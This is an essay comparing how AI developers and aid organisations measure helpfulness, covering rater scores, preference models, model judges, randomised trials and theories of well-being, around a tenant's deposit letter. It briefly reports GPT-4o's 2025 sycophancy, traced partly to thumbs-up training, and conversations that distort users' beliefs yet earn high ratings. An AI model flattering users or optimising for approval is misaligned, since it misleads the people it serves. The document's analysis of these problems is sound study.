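# Measuring Helpfulness by Asking the People Helped

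## Four ways to score the same piece of help

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train and test them for helpfulness, or how well an answer serves the person who asked. Most of the scores come from people hired to read the answers, or from other AI models. Similarly, the staff and funders of aid organisations, which provide food, cash, health care or training to people in need, have long judged much of the aid themselves. Researchers in that field have also asked recipients for their views and measured what happened to them afterwards, and the results do not always agree. People in both fields speak loosely of help that "works", which can mean at least five different things. One small example is enough to distinguish them.

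### The tenant's letter

Weeks after a tenant in England moves out of a flat, the landlord still has the deposit. The tenant asks an AI assistant for a letter demanding the money, sends it, and gets the full sum back within a month. Meanwhile, the company that runs the assistant shows the conversation to a rater, someone paid to judge an assistant's answers to other people's requests. The rater finds the letter clear and courteous and gives it six out of seven. In response to a prompt in the app, the tenant reports being very pleased. Asked again after the money arrives, the tenant says the letter worked.

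The rater score is a judgement of the letter's text. The rater can see whether the letter states the sum, sets a deadline and keeps a civil tone, but never learns what the landlord did. Satisfaction is how pleased the recipient (the person the help should benefit, here the tenant) says they are with the help, whatever its effect. A tenant can be delighted with a letter that the landlord throws away. Perceived impact is the difference the recipient believes the help made. A tenant who says "it worked" is claiming that without the letter, the landlord would have paid late, paid less or not paid at all. The outcome is what happened afterwards in the recipient's life. Here, a bank statement shows whether the landlord paid, when and how much.

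We can collect all four of those, but not the letter's causal effect, which is the outcome minus the counterfactual (what would have happened to the same tenant without the help). If the landlord had already sent the money when the letter arrived, the letter had no effect, but the rater's six, the tenant's pleasure and the bank statement would all be the same.

Tenants who get their deposit back after sending a letter may have got it back anyway. Landlord Today's *Vast majority of tenants get back most or all of deposits* (2025) gives figures from mydeposits, a government-authorised deposit scheme for England and Wales. Tenants recover all or part of the deposit in 90% of cases under one type of protection and in over 80% under the other, though these figures include partial refunds of any size. Generation Rent's *One in four renters struggles to retrieve full deposit after tenancy* reports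 a survey of the campaign group's own supporters. Of those who had paid a full deposit on their previous tenancy, 56% got all of it back, and 23% faced deductions they thought unreasonable. Tenants who ask an assistant for a letter are probably in more trouble than either group, so neither source provides the right baseline for them, but both give a sense of scale. If 100 tenants send such letters and 70 recover everything, but 56 of the 70 would have done so anyway, the letters made the difference for 14 people. All 70 have some reason to say that the letter worked, and none can tell from experience whether they are among the 14.

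A recipient's satisfaction can also differ from their own later view of the help. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with Claude that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Even the most common type of severe potential for distortion appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in the feedback that users submitted, conversations with moderate or severe potential received thumbs-up ratings at above the usual rate. Separately, the paper reports that some users sent messages the assistant had drafted and then regretted it, in phrases such as "it wasn't me". The tenant is at less risk of this regret, because a demand for a deposit is less personal than a love letter.

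### How companies train and test for helpfulness

An assistant starts out as a language model that has learned to continue text from a very large collection of documents. At that stage it might answer the tenant's request with a page of further complaints about landlords. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained such a model to follow requests. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters after a screening test. The raters wrote example answers, which the model learned to imitate. Raters then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model, called a preference model (OpenAI's term was "reward model"), learned from these rankings to predict which answer a rater would prefer. In the last step, the assistant produced new answers, the preference model scored them,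 and training adjusted the assistant to produce answers that scored higher.

In that last step, the preference model scores the tenant's letter by what it has learned from other texts that raters liked, so no person has to read it. The test also relied on raters' preferences, since its main measure was how often they preferred the assistant's answers to those of a baseline model. Raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their raters "are not the users who generated the prompts", so what a rater took the user to want might differ from what the user did want. Early in the project, the researchers also asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Asking a rater whether a letter will recover a deposit requires the same kind of speculation.

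A variant from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, brings the rater closer to the recipient. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers hold their own conversations with the model, ask for help with any text-based task, and pick the better of two replies at each turn. The crowdworkers were mostly free to decide what "helpful" meant. Because they acted as the users, they didn't have to guess what someone else wanted. But they still chose between replies before using the help, for example by sending a letter to a landlord.

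Both papers are dated, but the core of the method is still in use. Companies now also train on data that models generate from written principles, sometimes called a constitution, but human feedback "continues to play a central role", according to Sharma and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes the principal approach as training on outputs that human annotators rate positively. Outsiders cannot easily check the details, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) complains that the companies disclose little.

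A model judge is a language model prompted or trained to score another model's answers. In training, its feedback "replaces or supplements human judgments" and follows rules that people wrote, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025). In testing, a developer has the judge mark each answer against a list of criteria, such as whether the letter states the sum and gets the deposit rules right. Judges are cheaper and faster than people, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work in which strong judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat tasks. Many practical systems therefore run model judges continuously and have people audit a sample, according to *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026).

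An LLM judge can score consistently and still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* also mentions two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel. A judge that always agreed with raters would be a useful way to get their scores for less money, but its scores would contain no more information about the landlord than theirs do.

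### How aid organisations evaluate aid

Suppose that a housing charity had written the letter. Its staff would track how many letters went out, how quickly, and whether they stated the law correctly. The foundation that pays for the service might review it by reading the charity's reports, visiting the office and talking to the people who run it. Both are provider assessments, which are judgements of aid by those who fund or deliver it. A survey would measure satisfaction by asking the tenants whether they were pleased, and perceived impact by asking whether they thought the letter had helped. Finally, researchers might run a randomised trial and count how many deposits were returned.

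Careful monitoring can verify that each step of a programme takes place, but not that the programme has its intended effect. J-PAL's *Introduction to randomized evaluations* gives the example of a programme that delivers clean water. Households will fall ill less often only if they drink the treated water despite its different taste and stop rinsing fruit under the old tap. Surveys of recipients can reveal problems that staff do not report. *The Grand Bargain*, by Ground Truth Solutions and the OECD, found that aid staff in six countries were fairly satisfied with their own performance and unconvinced by recipients' criticisms.

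Some evaluators already work in both fields. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, by Abrol, Chia and colleagues, proposes four levels of testing for AI products meant to help poor people. First, developers check whether the model behaves as intended, for example whether a helpline for pregnant women recognises an emergency. Second, they check whether people use the product, and third, whether it changes what users think, feel and do. The fourth level is a trial of its effect on health, income or learning. On this view, funders should not demand a trial before the product works, because an unreliable helpline is unlikely to improve anyone's health. But without trials, they risk funding products that "feel good" over those that "actually do good". The tenant's rater works at the first level, and the causal effect is measured at the fourth.

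### What random assignment supplies

Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so evaluators have to estimate it, and J-PAL's *Why Randomize?* goes through the usual methods. One is to compare recipients with themselves before the help. The tenant got the deposit back after sending the letter, but some landlords simply pay late, so the money might have come anyway. Another is to compare tenants who sent a letter with tenants who did not. Those who write may be better organised and have photographs of the clean oven, which would make the letter look more effective than it is, or they may have worse landlords, which would make it look less effective. Statistical adjustment can correct only for measured differences.

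In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which eligible people get the help, then compare outcomes between the groups. Because the choice is random, the groups will be alike on average if they are large enough, even in ways nobody recorded. The outcomes of the people who didn't get the help then show roughly what would have happened to the others without it. To test the assistant, researchers might take 2,000 tenants who ask about a deposit, give a random half a drafted letter and the other half a page of general information, and compare how much deposit money each group has recovered three months later.

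In Indonesia, households entitled to subsidised rice were receiving only about a third of the benefit due to them, and researchers wanted to know whether identity cards that set out the rules would help. In the ideal experiment, which J-PAL likens to time travel, they would have handed out the cards, measured the rice households received, and then gone back to observe the same households without cards. Instead, they chose at random which villages would get them. If officials had chosen the villages, corrupt ones might have kept the cards out of theirs. The cards would then have gone to villages where the rice was arriving anyway, and would have seemed more effective than they were.

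No opinion, however expert or honest, can establish what difference the letter made, because everyone has seen only what happened with it. The landlord may have the best idea of what would have happened without it, but has little reason to tell.

Legal aid offers a real counterpart to the tenant's case. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) reports on a student-run law office at Harvard that represented people in appeals over unemployment benefits. The researchers describe the office's work as high in quality and well respected. More people wanted help than the office could take on, so the researchers randomised offers of representation across 207 cases. Of the claimants who received an offer, 76% won, compared with 72% of those who did not. The difference could easily be chance, since the 95% interval runs from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain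 of 16. The offer also delayed decisions by about two weeks, which probably hurt claimants who were waiting for money the state had wrongly refused them. Claimants who won after receiving an offer could reasonably have credited the office, even though those without an offer won almost as often.

The trial does not show that the lawyers were bad or that lawyers are useless. Some claimants without an offer could find representation elsewhere, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Greiner and Pattanayak also distinguish the effect on clients from the quality of the lawyering, because excellent advocacy may change little where the hearing is already easy for people who represent themselves. The result was very different in New York's housing court, where *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron et al., 2001) found final judgments against 22% of tenants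 with a lawyer and 51% of the comparison group. *Legal Assistance for Evictions* (Caspi and Rafkin, 2024) found that giving tenants in Memphis a lawyer cut eviction judgments within 180 days by 23 percentage points, but the effect shrank by about three quarters once an emergency rent programme expired. The value of the same help depended on what else was available in the city, which a reader could not have learned from the lawyers' letters.

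Trials measure an average over a group, so they don't show whether this tenant's letter changed the outcome. They also cover only the outcomes that researchers choose to record. The Harvard study took its outcomes from official files, so it did not count a claimant's relief at having someone at their side.

### The helper as grader

In both fields, the party that pays for or delivers the help also grades it. An AI company hires the raters, writes their instructions, trains the preference model and picks the model judge. An aid agency chooses its own indicators, employs the people who track them, and reports to a donor who also hopes the money was well spent. They may all be acting in good faith. Providers have the records and know the work, and a tenant may be a poor judge of whether a letter gets the law right. But the tenant is the one who finds out whether the deposit came back, and the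 grade doesn't depend on asking the person helped in either field.

Unlike many aid recipients, a user who dislikes an assistant can usually switch to a rival, and companies track whether people come back. A family in a refugee camp may have only one agency to deal with, so its presence in the queue doesn't show that it approves of the help. But returning to an assistant mostly shows satisfaction, so the tenant who would have got the deposit back without help will probably use the assistant again.

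A hired rater also has little in common with a donor. A donor has chosen the programme and has a reputation tied to it, but can also visit, ask for results, pay for a trial or withdraw the money. A rater has no programme to defend and no way to find out what happens after the letter is sent. When raters misjudge a letter, it is more likely because they don't know the tenant's situation than because they want the assistant to succeed. The company does want it to succeed, which makes it more like the donor, and it decides what the raters see and which question they answer.

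## Why the recipient's judgement might count most, and the objections

The case for asking the tenant, ahead of any rater or company, is that helping someone means benefiting them, and the person helped knows their own aims and circumstances better than anyone else does. So their judgement is the best measure of whether they were helped.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. You can know that you need the deposit by Friday and still not know what the landlord would have done without the letter, and people often misjudge such effects. A defender of the argument has to add that what recipients know matters more to the verdict than what they don't. That is plausible when the help is a wedding speech, but much less so when it is a course of antibiotics.

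The first premise is also ambiguous. An assistant can help with a letter, meaning that the letter gets written, or help the tenant, meaning that the tenant ends up better off. A barman who pours a customer's tenth whisky helps him drink without making him better off. The argument is about helping the person, so it requires an account of what makes a person better off.

### What would count as a benefit

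According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is ultimately good for a person, and usually sort theories of it into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories. An evaluator would ask the tenant a different question under each theory.

For a hedonist, a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, measured both by their intensity and duration. A satisfaction prompt at the end of a chat records how the tenant feels at only one moment, so a hedonist would do better to ask at intervals over several weeks how they feel and whether they are losing sleep over the money. The tenant can report present anxiety very reliably, but is less reliable about how anxious they were last month. The best-known objection to hedonism is the experience machine, a thought experiment about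 a device that supplies a lifetime of pleasant but unreal experiences. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they want more from life than good feelings. Similarly, if an assistant falsely convinced the tenant that the money was on its way, it would score well on the hedonist's survey until the rent was due.

John Stuart Mill, a hedonist, thought that some pleasures were better in quality than others, and that only people who had experienced both were competent to judge. Few recipients meet that standard. For example, a tenant who has only had letters from an assistant can't compare them with an hour of a housing lawyer's time.

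On a desire theory, things go well for people when what they want happens, whether or not they feel anything about it. The evaluator should then ask the tenant before the help arrives what they want from it, and later check the bank statement to see whether it happened. The recipient has final authority over the aim but no special authority on whether it was achieved. Some versions count only what people would want under better conditions, such as being fully informed. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, classes a theory as subjective if it ties a person's good to attitudes the person has, or would have in idealised conditions. The difference matters if the tenant wants both to send a furious letter and to get the money, but the letter will make the landlord more determined not to pay.

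Under an objective-list theory, some things are good for people whatever their attitude to them. The psychologist Martin Seligman, for example, has proposed positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. An evaluator with a list would ask the tenant for facts, such as whether they have somewhere to live and whether they could write the next letter themselves. Whoever drew up the list, rather than the recipient, would decide what counts as a benefit. Aid researchers do something close to this when they measure income, illness and years of schooling.

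The three theories of well-being largely agree that getting a deposit back benefits a tenant, who worries less, has what they wanted and can pay for housing. The philosopher T.M. Scanlon argues that we have duties to benefit people in specific ways, such as relieving their pain, and can do without a general notion of well-being. An evaluator with a narrow task could take the same view. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that we need the notion to weigh one benefit against another. For example, if someone enjoys talking to an assistant every evening for a year but sees less of their friends, the evaluator has to weigh that enjoyment against the lost time with friends.

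### Who knows the recipient best

Mill gave the classic defence of the second premise in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people have more at stake in their own lives than anyone else, and that even an ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than an outsider can. When society interferes, it relies on general presumptions that may be wrong or may not fit the case. A rater reading the tenant's letter is such an outsider. Only the tenant knows if the landlord is also their uncle, in which case the letter may need a very different tone.

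Mill made an exception for education. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he argued that buyers can usually judge material goods, but that "the uncultivated cannot be competent judges of cultivation." Much of the help people want from assistants is like education in this way, because they ask about subjects they don't know. In England, for example, a court can order a landlord who failed to protect a tenant's deposit to pay the tenant up to three times its value, in addition to returning it. A tenant who doesn't know about this penalty would be delighted with an assistant's letter that recovered only the deposit, but a housing lawyer would notice that it left out the larger claim.

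So the tenant should have more authority on what the letter was meant to achieve, and the lawyer on whether it was a good way to achieve it. A harder objection is that deprivation may shape people's aims. Those who have had little for a long time may come to want little, which philosophers call adaptive preferences. The economist Amartya Sen cited a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Almost half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with about one in forty of the widows, although widows were an especially deprived group. An agency that allotted medical care according to these complaints would have given it to the widowers.

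In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water. They did not seem angry about their conditions until a government programme encouraged them to think about them. They then began to demand water, electricity and a health visitor. Satisfaction surveys taken before and after would probably have made the programme look like a failure. Nussbaum concludes that we should judge how people are doing by a list of things everyone should be able to do and be, and treat their contentment as weaker evidence.

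Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warns outsiders against concluding that people who seem to accept deprivation can't judge for themselves. A woman who eats last and least may know that she is hungry, and may have decided that a quarrel with her husband's family would be worse. Khader still thinks outsiders may question a preference if it conflicts with basic flourishing and the person would probably give it up in better conditions. But they should do so by talking with the person, who may have reasons they haven't seen.

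Low expectations could distort the ratings of AI assistants in a similar way. A tenant who assumes that landlords always keep deposits will be thrilled to get half of one back. If people used to bad service are easily pleased, an assistant could serve them worst and still get its highest ratings from them. Khader's approach suggests a partial remedy, which is to tell tenants what people in their position usually recover before asking them to rate the help.

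Paternalism is overriding people's choices for their own good. A researcher who decides that a delighted tenant was badly served hasn't overridden any of the tenant's choices. But if the company trains the assistant on the researcher's verdicts, later users will get the answers the researcher thinks are good for them, whether or not they would have chosen those answers.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft paternalism, which interferes only with choices that are uninformed or not really voluntary, from hard paternalism, which overrides informed choices too. Mill accepted a case of soft paternalism, in which an officer may hold someone back from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, because they don't want to fall into the river. But an assistant nearly always has time to warn, so it can tell the tenant that the furious letter may backfire and then write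 it anyway.

Others would allow more interference, because people predictably fall short of their own standards, for example in saving money or taking their medicine. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein propose arranging choices so that people end up better off "as judged by themselves", while leaving them free to choose otherwise. But whoever arranges the choices has to guess what people would judge to be better, and may have interests of their own. An AI company earns more when people use its product more, so there is reason to be wary when it claims to know what they really want.

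### A say for people who judge badly

There would be reason to ask recipients even if they were very bad judges of what helps them, because an organisation with power over people's lives owes them an explanation of what it does and a chance to object. A court hears both sides of a deposit dispute even when the paperwork leaves little doubt, and the hearing would be worth having even if it rarely changed the result.

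Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), contrast two views of who is entitled to hold the powerful to account: the people who entrusted them with power, or the people affected by what they do. Donors and investors have the stronger claim under the first view, and aid recipients and users under the second.

This argument is a poor defence of ratings because it gives no reason to treat people's answers as accurate measurements. It supports giving people a hearing, a reply and some power to change what happens, all of which are part of constituent feedback (regular, structured collection of recipients' views, with a reply and changes based on what they said). A company could satisfy it by answering complaints in public and acting on them, even if it trained its models on something else entirely, but not by training on a billion thumbs-up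 ratings without replying to anybody. The argument also covers people who never chose to deal with the assistant, including the landlord.

### Now, later and on reflection

"The recipient's judgement" can mean a judgement made at any of three times, and the tenant might answer differently at each. When the letter appears on the screen, the tenant knows what they wanted and whether the letter sounds right. A month later they also know what the landlord did, which usually improves their judgement but also lets luck affect it. A good letter can fail because the landlord is bankrupt, and a bad one can seem to work because the landlord was about to pay anyway. After years of use, the help may also have changed the recipient. Someone who has relied on an assistant for two years may have come to see that reliance as normal.

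The third is the judgement the tenant would reach with the relevant facts and time to think. It is closest to what the better-informed desire theories require, but nobody can observe it directly. An evaluator can approximate it by having a housing lawyer explain to the tenant what the letter left out and then asking the tenant for a rating. Without such a step, a claim about what the tenant would want on reflection is only somebody else's guess, and a helper could use it as an excuse to ignore what the tenant says.

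OpenAI addresses this danger in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the passage from the October 2026 version. OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" or "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Its example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may raise that possibility and help the user think, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made.

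### Flattery, strictness and help that nobody notices

Suppose the tenant drafts a rambling letter and the assistant calls it superb. The tenant is pleased, and the better the flattery works, the less their rating will reveal it. Asking later may help if the landlord ignores the letter and the tenant connects that to how it was written. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of truth or their interests. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that the company attributed this partly to an additional training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Flattery is a strong objection to relying on approval at the moment of help, but a much weaker one to relying on informed reflection, since few people would approve of the praise once they knew it was empty.

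A strict teacher presents the reverse problem, because a student who is annoyed in October may be grateful in June. But some students who resent a strict teacher have had a bad one, and the claim that they will be grateful later is credible only if someone asks them later. It also matters whether the person wanted to be taught. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of the values and behaviour it intends for its models, Askell and Carlsmith accept reliance on the assistant if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. Similarly, a tenant who wants a deposit back doesn't need to study housing law.

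Sometimes the recipient doesn't notice the help. Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler (2000) had couples keep daily diaries while one partner prepared for the bar exam, which qualifies lawyers in the United States. The exam-taker recorded support received, and the other partner recorded support given. Many supportive acts appeared only in the giver's diary, and those acts were associated with better adjustment to the stress of the exam. Bolger and colleagues suggest that noticing support causes some distress, perhaps because it makes people feel indebted or less capable.

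The finding seems to undermine recipients' reports, since they would leave out the most useful help. But nobody assigned the support at random, so something else about the couple or the day might explain the pattern. Maisel and Gable (2009) followed 67 cohabiting couples and found that visible and invisible support were both associated with less sadness and anxiety, but only when the support was responsive (roughly, attuned to what the partner needed). This suggests that support can still help when the recipient notices it.

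Even in the bar exam study, the exam-takers reported their own moods, which they could do without knowing what had contributed to them. An evaluator who suspects that help is going unnoticed should therefore ask recipients how they are, get the record of help from somewhere else, and compare the two. An assistant that corrects a wrong date in the tenant's letter without mentioning it may do more good than one that announces every change. But unannounced help can turn into steering, and the tenant can't object to it without knowing about it.

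### When the help harms someone else

Now suppose that the tenant did wreck the oven and asks the assistant for a letter claiming that it was spotless. The landlord believes the letter and pays. The assistant has benefited the tenant, so the first premise holds, and the tenant would probably approve of the letter immediately, a month later and after careful thought. But the tenant's report only measures what the tenant gained, so an evaluator needs another way to measure the landlord's loss.

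Askell and Carlsmith compare the assistant to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. They separate principals, whose instructions the assistant should follow, from third parties, whose interests it should take into account. OpenAI has a similar concern. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values, and one of them, care, includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

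Helping one person can also harm others without any dishonesty. If an assistant improves one applicant's cover letter and that applicant gets the job, another applicant doesn't. Every successful user could truthfully say that the assistant helped, but adding up their reports would overstate the benefit to applicants as a group.

### What developers aim at, and one attempt to test it

Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to attend to a person's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and long-term well-being, and they reject the idea that helpfulness means "pleasing the user". Their view combines a desire theory with a concern for how the person's life goes, and it leaves the model to judge how to weigh them. They regard flattery as corrosive and paternalism as disrespectful. They also want people to leave a conversation "feeling better off" and to have actually benefited.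 A survey could measure whether people feel better off, but it could not show on its own whether they had benefited.

OpenAI worries that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. These documents are good evidence of what the companies intend, but GPT-4o's flattery showed that a model may not do what they intend, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that training may fall short.

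HumanAgencyBench, a benchmark by Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), tests part of this by scoring assistants on how well they support users' agency, or capacity to shape their own future. A language model wrote 500 user messages for each of six kinds of behaviour, and a model judge gave each reply up to ten points, with deductions for listed faults. In one set of tests, the simulated user asks the assistant to become, say, their boyfriend or financial adviser, and the assistant loses points if it agrees. The design deliberately separates agreeing with users from supporting their agency.

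The benchmark also penalises some paternalism. In another set of tests, the user holds an odd value, such as a fondness for palindromic numbers, and must choose between that value and money. An assistant that steers the user towards the money loses points. Anthropic's models scored highest of any developer's on the benchmark overall but lowest on this part, averaging 23%. Companies have since replaced the 20 models tested, which date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores now matter less than the method.

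The strict teacher also appears here, in a case where a simulated statistics student asks why a measure of fit gets worse as they add variables, and asks the assistant not to explain it directly. One model got full marks for replying with questions and a small experiment to try, while another got zero for just explaining. This is the easy version of the case, because the student asked for strictness. Even so, when Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people score a sample of the replies, the judge's scores matched theirs least on whether a reply encouraged learning, and most on whether the assistant had left important life decisions to the user.

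No recipient takes part in HumanAgencyBench. A model plays the user, and the researchers decided in advance what supports agency. They acknowledge that some people, such as experienced users who want an immediate answer instead of a clarifying question, would prefer assistants with lower scores. The benchmark can detect an assistant that gives way too easily, but someone would have to ask users to find out whether they would welcome one that resists.

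### When the user is a doctor

So far the user has also been the person who should benefit. But if a doctor asks an assistant to draft a letter explaining a patient's test results, the doctor gives the instructions and the patient bears the consequences. In Askell and Carlsmith's terms, the doctor is a principal and the patient a third party. It would be strange to use that distinction to decide whose benefit to measure, since the letter exists for the patient, though it is a sensible way to decide whose instructions count.

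The purpose of the help is a better guide to who the recipient is. If the hospital bought the assistant to save doctors time, doctors receive that benefit and can report on it. If the hospital also expects patients to understand their results better, patients are the recipients of that benefit. The doctor's satisfaction is weak evidence of whether patients understand, because a doctor may be delighted with a fluent letter that leaves the patient frightened and confused.

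The doctor and the patient also know different things. The doctor can check whether the letter gives the right result and dose, while the patient knows whether they understood it, whether they took the tablets and how they felt afterwards. Neither can tell from one case whether patients do better because of the assistant. Even if the assistant was only meant to save time, what it writes affects patients, so the argument from accountability gives them a claim to be heard, though they can only make that claim if they know an assistant was involved.

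## What raters and model judges can and cannot see

Because a company can't follow up with every tenant to find out what happened with the letter, it samples some requests, tells raters what to look for and turns their choices into scores. Each step can lose information about the tenant.

### From a request to a score

The company first decides which requests to score. Outside researchers often use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models and agreed to share their chats. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared it with conversations on Microsoft's Bing Copilot and concluded that heavy, skilled users are greatly over-represented in WildChat. By the end of the periods they studied, requests to generate text made up 55% of WildChat conversations but only 12% of Copilot's. A developer who used a test based on WildChat would learn little about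 a tenant who has never used an assistant and types one vague sentence.

Raters need instructions, and the questions that are easy to ask them may not be the ones that matter to the user. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had professional script writers compose everyday dialogues, such as a customer trying to cancel a subscription. Models then wrote alternative versions of single turns, and raters compared these with the writers' originals. In pilot studies, raters struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another, so the researchers asked only whether each reply was reasonable. That made the raters' task easier, but all the models then scored about the same.

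Asking outside raters more questions doesn't necessarily yield more information. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) found that outsiders' ratings of many separate qualities collapsed into one overall impression, which psychologists call a halo effect. A rater who likes the letter's tone may also rate its legal accuracy higher. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) used another approach, in which outsiders rated a conversation as if they were the user. But a rater who imagines being the tenant still lacks facts the tenant knows, such as that the landlord is also their uncle.

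For training, raters usually see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. This is easier than scoring each answer, because a strict rater and a generous one can make the same choice. But they choose before anyone has used either answer, and *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much that matters. The study gave 126 people maths and trivia questions, each with two step-by-step plans written by language models. People picked the plan they expected to help more, then worked with one of the two, chosen at random. Their picks predicted which plan led to quicker and more accurate answers less than 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Six preference models and a model judge did no better.

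People in that experiment liked plans that were short or echoed the wording of the question, but neither trait predicted success. They had to solve the problems themselves, so they were recipients of help rather than hired raters. Asking the tenant instead of a rater therefore won't help much if the tenant also has to choose between two letters before sending either.

### Turning choices into a preference model

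To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores *s*(A) and *s*(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*(A) − *s*(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. Suppose that 75 of 100 raters prefer a firm letter, A, to a gentle letter, B. The score gap that reproduces this split is the natural logarithm of 75/25, or 1.099. If 60 of 100 raters prefer B to a rambling letter, C, the gap between B and C is the logarithm of 60/40, or 0.405. A's lead over C is then 1.504, and the formula predicts that 82% of raters would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them. Only the gaps matter, so adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions.

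A preference model has to score letters that no rater has seen, so it is a neural network that reads the request and the answer and produces a score, rather than a list of stored scores. In training, each rater's choice adds a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice. If the model scores A 1.099 higher than B, choosing A adds a penalty of 0.29 and choosing B adds 1.39. Training adjusts the network to make the total penalty as small as possible.

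In its usual form, this method gives an answer the same score for every user. The 25 raters who preferred the gentle letter may have judged badly, or they may have been thinking of a landlord who lives next door. The formula treats both errors and differences in circumstance as random variation around a shared preference. If two tenants type the same request, the preference model gives the firm letter the same score for both, whatever their landlords are like.

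A model judge needs no such training, but details that should be irrelevant can change its verdict. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* reviews research that found judges comparing two answers are sensitive to the order of the answers and tend to favour their own writing. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges score each answer ten times. The scores varied between runs and bunched near the top of the scale, with preferred answers often above eight out of ten and rejected ones only slightly lower. Developers can make the scores steadier by swapping the order of the answers, averaging several runs or combining judges from different companies.

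### How often judges agree

Two raters who each approve half of all letters at random will agree on about 50% of them. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If the two raters instead agreed on 75% of letters, kappa would be 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works for more than two raters.

Five people rated every model-written turn in UPHELD, the dataset of dialogues that Subasic and colleagues collected. Average kappa was 0.33, and all five raters agreed on only about a quarter of the items. Model judges did best where people agreed. In one yes-or-no version, the judge matched the most common human score 93% of the time when all five raters gave it, and about 76% when only two did. The raters judged whether a turn was reasonable and how closely it matched a script writer's version, so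 these figures don't show how well people agree about helpfulness. But *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) also reports only moderate agreement, with an average alpha of 0.44, among 109 crowd workers who rated conversations with recommendation systems.

Model judges can agree with each other much more closely. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), four of them reached an alpha of 0.87 on 250 answers. Two were from OpenAI and two from Google, and models with similar training may share mistakes as well as good judgement.

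Model judges can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026), in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, showed human annotators 175 pairs of conversations about booking hotels and restaurants. For each pair, two annotators chose the conversation they thought the customer would find more satisfying, or called it a tie. The annotators agreed with each other 47.4% of the time, and with two model judges 59.0% of the time on average. Excluding ties, the figures were 65.1% and 76.3%.

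A judge can agree with each annotator more often than the annotators agree with each other, even without any special insight. Suppose each of two annotators gives the majority verdict 80% of the time, independently of the other. With two options, the annotators will agree on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a judge that always gives the majority verdict will agree with each of them on 80%. A good judge can filter out individual annotators' slips in this way, which is useful if the majority is right. Nobody could check whether it was right in this study, because a language model had played the customer, so Shoaeinaeini and colleagues describe the judges' verdicts as presumed satisfaction.

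### Agreeing and being wrong

Judges who agree with one another are measuring the same thing, but testing their validity, or whether they are measuring the right thing, requires evidence from outside the group. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) had such evidence for customer service. Its assistants had to change flights and handle shop orders for customers played by a language model. A program then checked, mostly by looking at the database, whether the assistant had done what the customer needed.

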